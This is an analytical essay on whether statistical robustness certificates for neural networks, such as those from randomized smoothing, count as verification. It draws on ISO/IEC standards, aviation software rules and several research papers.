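ISO/IEC 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The definition doesn't mention proof, so a statistical test can provide the evidence if it can address the specified requirement.

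Part 1 sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on data and check it against a target. Formal methods prove that a property holds over a domain, a defined set of inputs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. According to Part 1, none of these methods currently assesses robustness as a whole, and an evaluator has to combine several partial indicators.

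According to Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series (2023), on formal methods, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving this requires formal analysis.

ISO lists Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development, and voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 (2025) describes methods for estimating the probability of a failure as "not sound", although they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. It also includes statistical tests in the verification and validation stage of a system's life. These statements are compatible because a statistical test can meet the general definition of verification without being sound.

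The draft's rule for passing such a test is weaker than statistical model checking requires. The developer sets a threshold in advance, and the network passes if its measured failure rate is lower. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the true failure rate is 1.2% and the tester draws 300 inputs. The network will pass about 30% of the time, even though its true failure rate is above the threshold. Requiring the upper confidence limit to be below 1% would reduce that chance to under 3%. The draft mentions hypothesis tests as one option but doesn't require them in general.

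A related draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), groups formal methods, simulation and evaluation as "verification and validation analysis", which complements testing. Evaluation includes statistical measures such as benchmark scores. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC registered a second final draft on 6 February 2026.

In civil aviation, the main software standard, DO-178C, treats verification as a combination of reviews, analyses and tests. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace some of that work if the method is sound, so a smoothing certificate wouldn't qualify as formal analysis. Both documents assume that people write software from explicit requirements, which is a poor fit for a trained network. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, lists newer aviation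 efforts, including a roadmap from the Federal Aviation Administration and a taxonomy from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE.

Whether a certificate counts as verification therefore depends on the definition:

| Meaning of verification | Proof of local robustness | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a model meets a specification | Yes | No, because its premise depends on samples |
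| Hypothesis test with two bounded errors | Stronger than required | Only if the tester also limits missed certificates |
| Check that code solves its equations | No | No |
| Objective evidence that a specified requirement is met | Yes | Yes, if the requirement allows a stated chance of error |

### Whether only a proof can verify

On the strictest view, only a proof counts as verification. In ordinary use, "verified" suggests that a property holds, whereas a smoothing certificate shows only that the property was certified by a procedure that is rarely wrong. Reserving the word for proofs would prevent readers from confusing them with statistical certificates.

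This rule is hard to apply consistently. Leading verifiers usually report an answer without a proof that others can check, so a strict reading would exclude most of their results too. A looser reading would include those results despite the risk of bugs, but still exclude a smoothing certificate, no matter how low its α.

The rule also works badly for probabilistic requirements. Suppose a camera system must give the same answer in at least 99.9% of noisy frames. Proving this may be infeasible for a large network, but several thousand samples can provide strong evidence. Under the rule, the requirement would still count as unverified, just like one that nobody has tested.

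A better solution is to call proofs "formal verification" and to label statistical results as statistical. *Science of Safe AI* already makes this distinction. According to the paper, formal verification provides guarantees but scales poorly, while "probabilistic and statistical verification" provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### Whether a bounded error probability is enough

On a more permissive view, a statistical certificate verifies its claim if the claim is exact and the chance of error has a known limit. For smoothing, an exact claim might be that the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 predicts the same class for every input within ℓ2 distance 0.5 of a particular image. The certificate should also state that it comes from one planned run of a procedure with a failure probability of at most 0.001.

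However, a limit on false certificates is not enough, because the program described earlier, which ignores the network and issues certificates at random, also meets it.

Statistical model checking excludes this program by also limiting the other error, the rejection of clearly acceptable systems. A test that ignores the system can't meet both limits when they are small. If both are 0.1%, the test must accept at least 99.9% of clearly acceptable systems and at most 0.1% of clearly unacceptable ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a system is clearly acceptable rather than clearly unacceptable by at least 999. The final probability still depends on the starting odds, and someone who started at 999 to 1 against the system could end up at even odds.

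CERTIFY's standard guarantee limits only how often it issues a false certificate, since the program is allowed to abstain on any input. But a tester can calculate how often it fails to issue a true one. With σ = 0.5, a run with 100,000 samples will practically always certify a radius of 1.0 if the base classifier returns the leading class on 99% of noisy copies. Inputs closer to the required 97.7% may or may not be certified.

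When a test controls both errors, we can reasonably say that it has verified the stated claim in the sense used in statistical model checking. It also satisfies ISO/IEC's general definition of verification if the requirement permits that chance of error. The test is still not a sound method, even with a lower α.

### Proofs about models and proofs about machines

*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) recounts the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 objection to program verification, which casts doubt on the special status of proofs. Fetzer argued that a proof cannot guarantee what a computer will do, because the proof concerns an abstract mathematical object and the program runs in the memory of a physical machine. He concluded that program verification confuses mathematical knowledge with knowledge from observation.

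Paulson replies that physicists also prove theorems about models, and that these theorems help them predict the real world. Newton's laws are wrong about electrons and black holes but accurate enough to land people on the moon. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of all its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, and how fast the kernel runs. They also check that its interface does what they intended and that it works with other software. Paulson adds that researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a C compiler, and that the evidence suggests verified code doesn't yield bugs.

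Testing is also limited, because a system that works on the tested inputs can still fail on others. An experienced motorist can predict from a short drive how a car will handle on a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully and yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Adversarial examples are failures of this kind, and random tests would rarely find them.

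Paulson's reply shows that proofs about models can be useful, but how useful they are depends on how closely the model matches the machine. The record for neural networks is less reassuring than seL4's, because rounding and faulty verifiers have produced false certificates. Fetzer's argument also applies to the smoothing theorem, which assumes ideal noise, although the tester at least samples the base classifier that actually runs.

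### What a local certificate leaves out

A third position is that neither kind of certificate verifies a system, because local robustness is a small part of correct behaviour. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues for this in detail. It considers a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with 75% probability. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify every possible input at a radius of about 0.34. These certificates would all be true, but the classifier would be right only 10% of the time on a test with ten equally common classes.

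Proofs have the same limitation. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same scores for every input, so an exact verifier can prove that it is robust at any radius. Certified accuracy reveals the problem in both cases because it counts only correct answers. But measuring it requires labels, which a deployed system doesn't have for new inputs.

A system can also certify an input that an attacker has already altered. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat until the classifier answers "dog", and the system then certifies the altered image at a radius of 0.3. The certificate is true, but the answer it certifies as stable is wrong. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the existence of a certificate doesn't show whether an input is clean, and argue that only the absence of one gives reliable, actionable information.

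If the size of an attack has a known limit, a certificate for the received image can show that the attack didn't change the classifier's answer. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original must then lie within the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same answer, although that answer may be wrong. With a radius of 0.3, the original could lie outside the region, and the certificate would not rule out a successful attack.

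Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, leaving them less space to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, which conflicts with the goal of letting outsiders check the certificates. One compromise is to publish certificates for test images and keep those for live inputs private.

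The choice of distance is another limit. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting between distances. If a certificate has radius r in ℓp distance and inputs have d coordinates, it guarantees an ℓq radius of only

r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

where 1/q is 0 for ℓ∞ distance. With p = 2, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is r/√d, the limit given earlier for smoothing.

Neither distance matches human judgement. If a CIFAR-10 image contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by the full range, for an ℓ2 distance of about 9.8. A person would barely notice the shift, but that distance is more than three times the largest radius in the smoothing results described earlier. *Science of Safe AI* similarly argues that limits on ℓp distance poorly describe rain, fog and deliberate changes to a scene.

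A larger radius isn't always better. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, every image is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from plain grey. A classifier that correctly labels a picture of a cat and is robust at this radius around it must therefore label plain grey a cat. Robustness around a picture of a dog would likewise require it to label plain grey a dog, so it can't be robust around both pictures and still tell the two animals apart.

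These gaps come from the property more than from the method of proof. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish geometric properties such as local robustness from domain-specific ones that depend on what the inputs mean. Under one domain-specific property, an ACAS Xu aircraft network must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property covers a range of flight situations and concerns safety directly. Engineers could write it because the five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, but nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for the pixels in an image of a pedestrian.

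Cullen and colleagues consider the argument that even a partial guarantee improves security. They respond that people may treat the certificate as complete protection and neglect other measures, which they call security theatre. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with measurements of how people use robustness certificates.

The third position is right about systems, but it doesn't show that a certificate fails to verify the property it states. A pressure test on one valve is still useful when the rest of the power station is untested. However, the whole classifier shouldn't be described as verified when the evidence covers only small regions around particular inputs.

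### From certified test inputs to future inputs

A deductive certificate also becomes part of a statistical argument when people use it to predict performance. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 600 of 1,000 test inputs. The 600 proofs have no sampling error, but the claim that 60% of future inputs will be certifiable is an estimate from a sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 9,200 test inputs.

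If the 600 certificates came from smoothing with α = 0.001, the correction for false certificates would again be small compared with this margin of error. So for claims about a population of inputs, the choice between proof and sampling matters much less than the number of test inputs.

The interval also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample from the population the system will face. Suppose 80% of the test images show daylight scenes and 20% show night scenes, and that 70% of the daylight images and 20% of the night images are certifiable. The overall figure is 60%. If half of the images in use show night scenes, it drops to 45%, far outside the interval. More proofs on the original test set wouldn't reveal the drop.

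The certified regions also cover few future inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive, so specifications approximate them with small regions around known examples. A new photograph almost never falls inside one of these regions. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series also states that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other samples in the dataset.

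A system-level claim needs a different quantity, the probability of a wrong answer on inputs that arise in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose guarantees of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε limits how often the network is wrong, and δ limits the chance that the statement about ε is false. The network's error rate corresponds to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard.

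Bensalem and colleagues contrast a "binary" view, in which engineers find a definite boundary between safe and unsafe operation, with a "probabilistic" view. They favour the probabilistic view for systems that use AI, because these systems work in open environments that nobody can fully specify, where they consider deterministic guarantees infeasible. This is a good argument against expecting a proof about everything a car might encounter, but it doesn't apply to proofs about a fixed network and a defined set of inputs.

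Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a monitor that compares each new input with groups of earlier inputs on which the network was right or wrong. A monitor that raised an alarm for every input would make the system safe but useless, so a guarantee about errors must come with a figure for how often the system gives an answer. They leave deriving the combined guarantee to future work, and that guarantee would still depend on data that resemble actual use. The draft of Part 3 therefore requires developers to keep collecting representative data after deployment and to check the network against the same thresholds.

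Certifying each input as it arrives removes the need to predict whether it will be certifiable. The certificate then applies to that input, but it still doesn't show that the network's answer is correct.

Another option is to prove a global property. Cullen and colleagues describe networks that can abstain and that, for any two inputs within distance ε of each other, give the same answer or abstain on at least one. The proof covers every future input. But a network that always abstains would also have this property, and only a sample of inputs from actual use can show how often a particular network will abstain.
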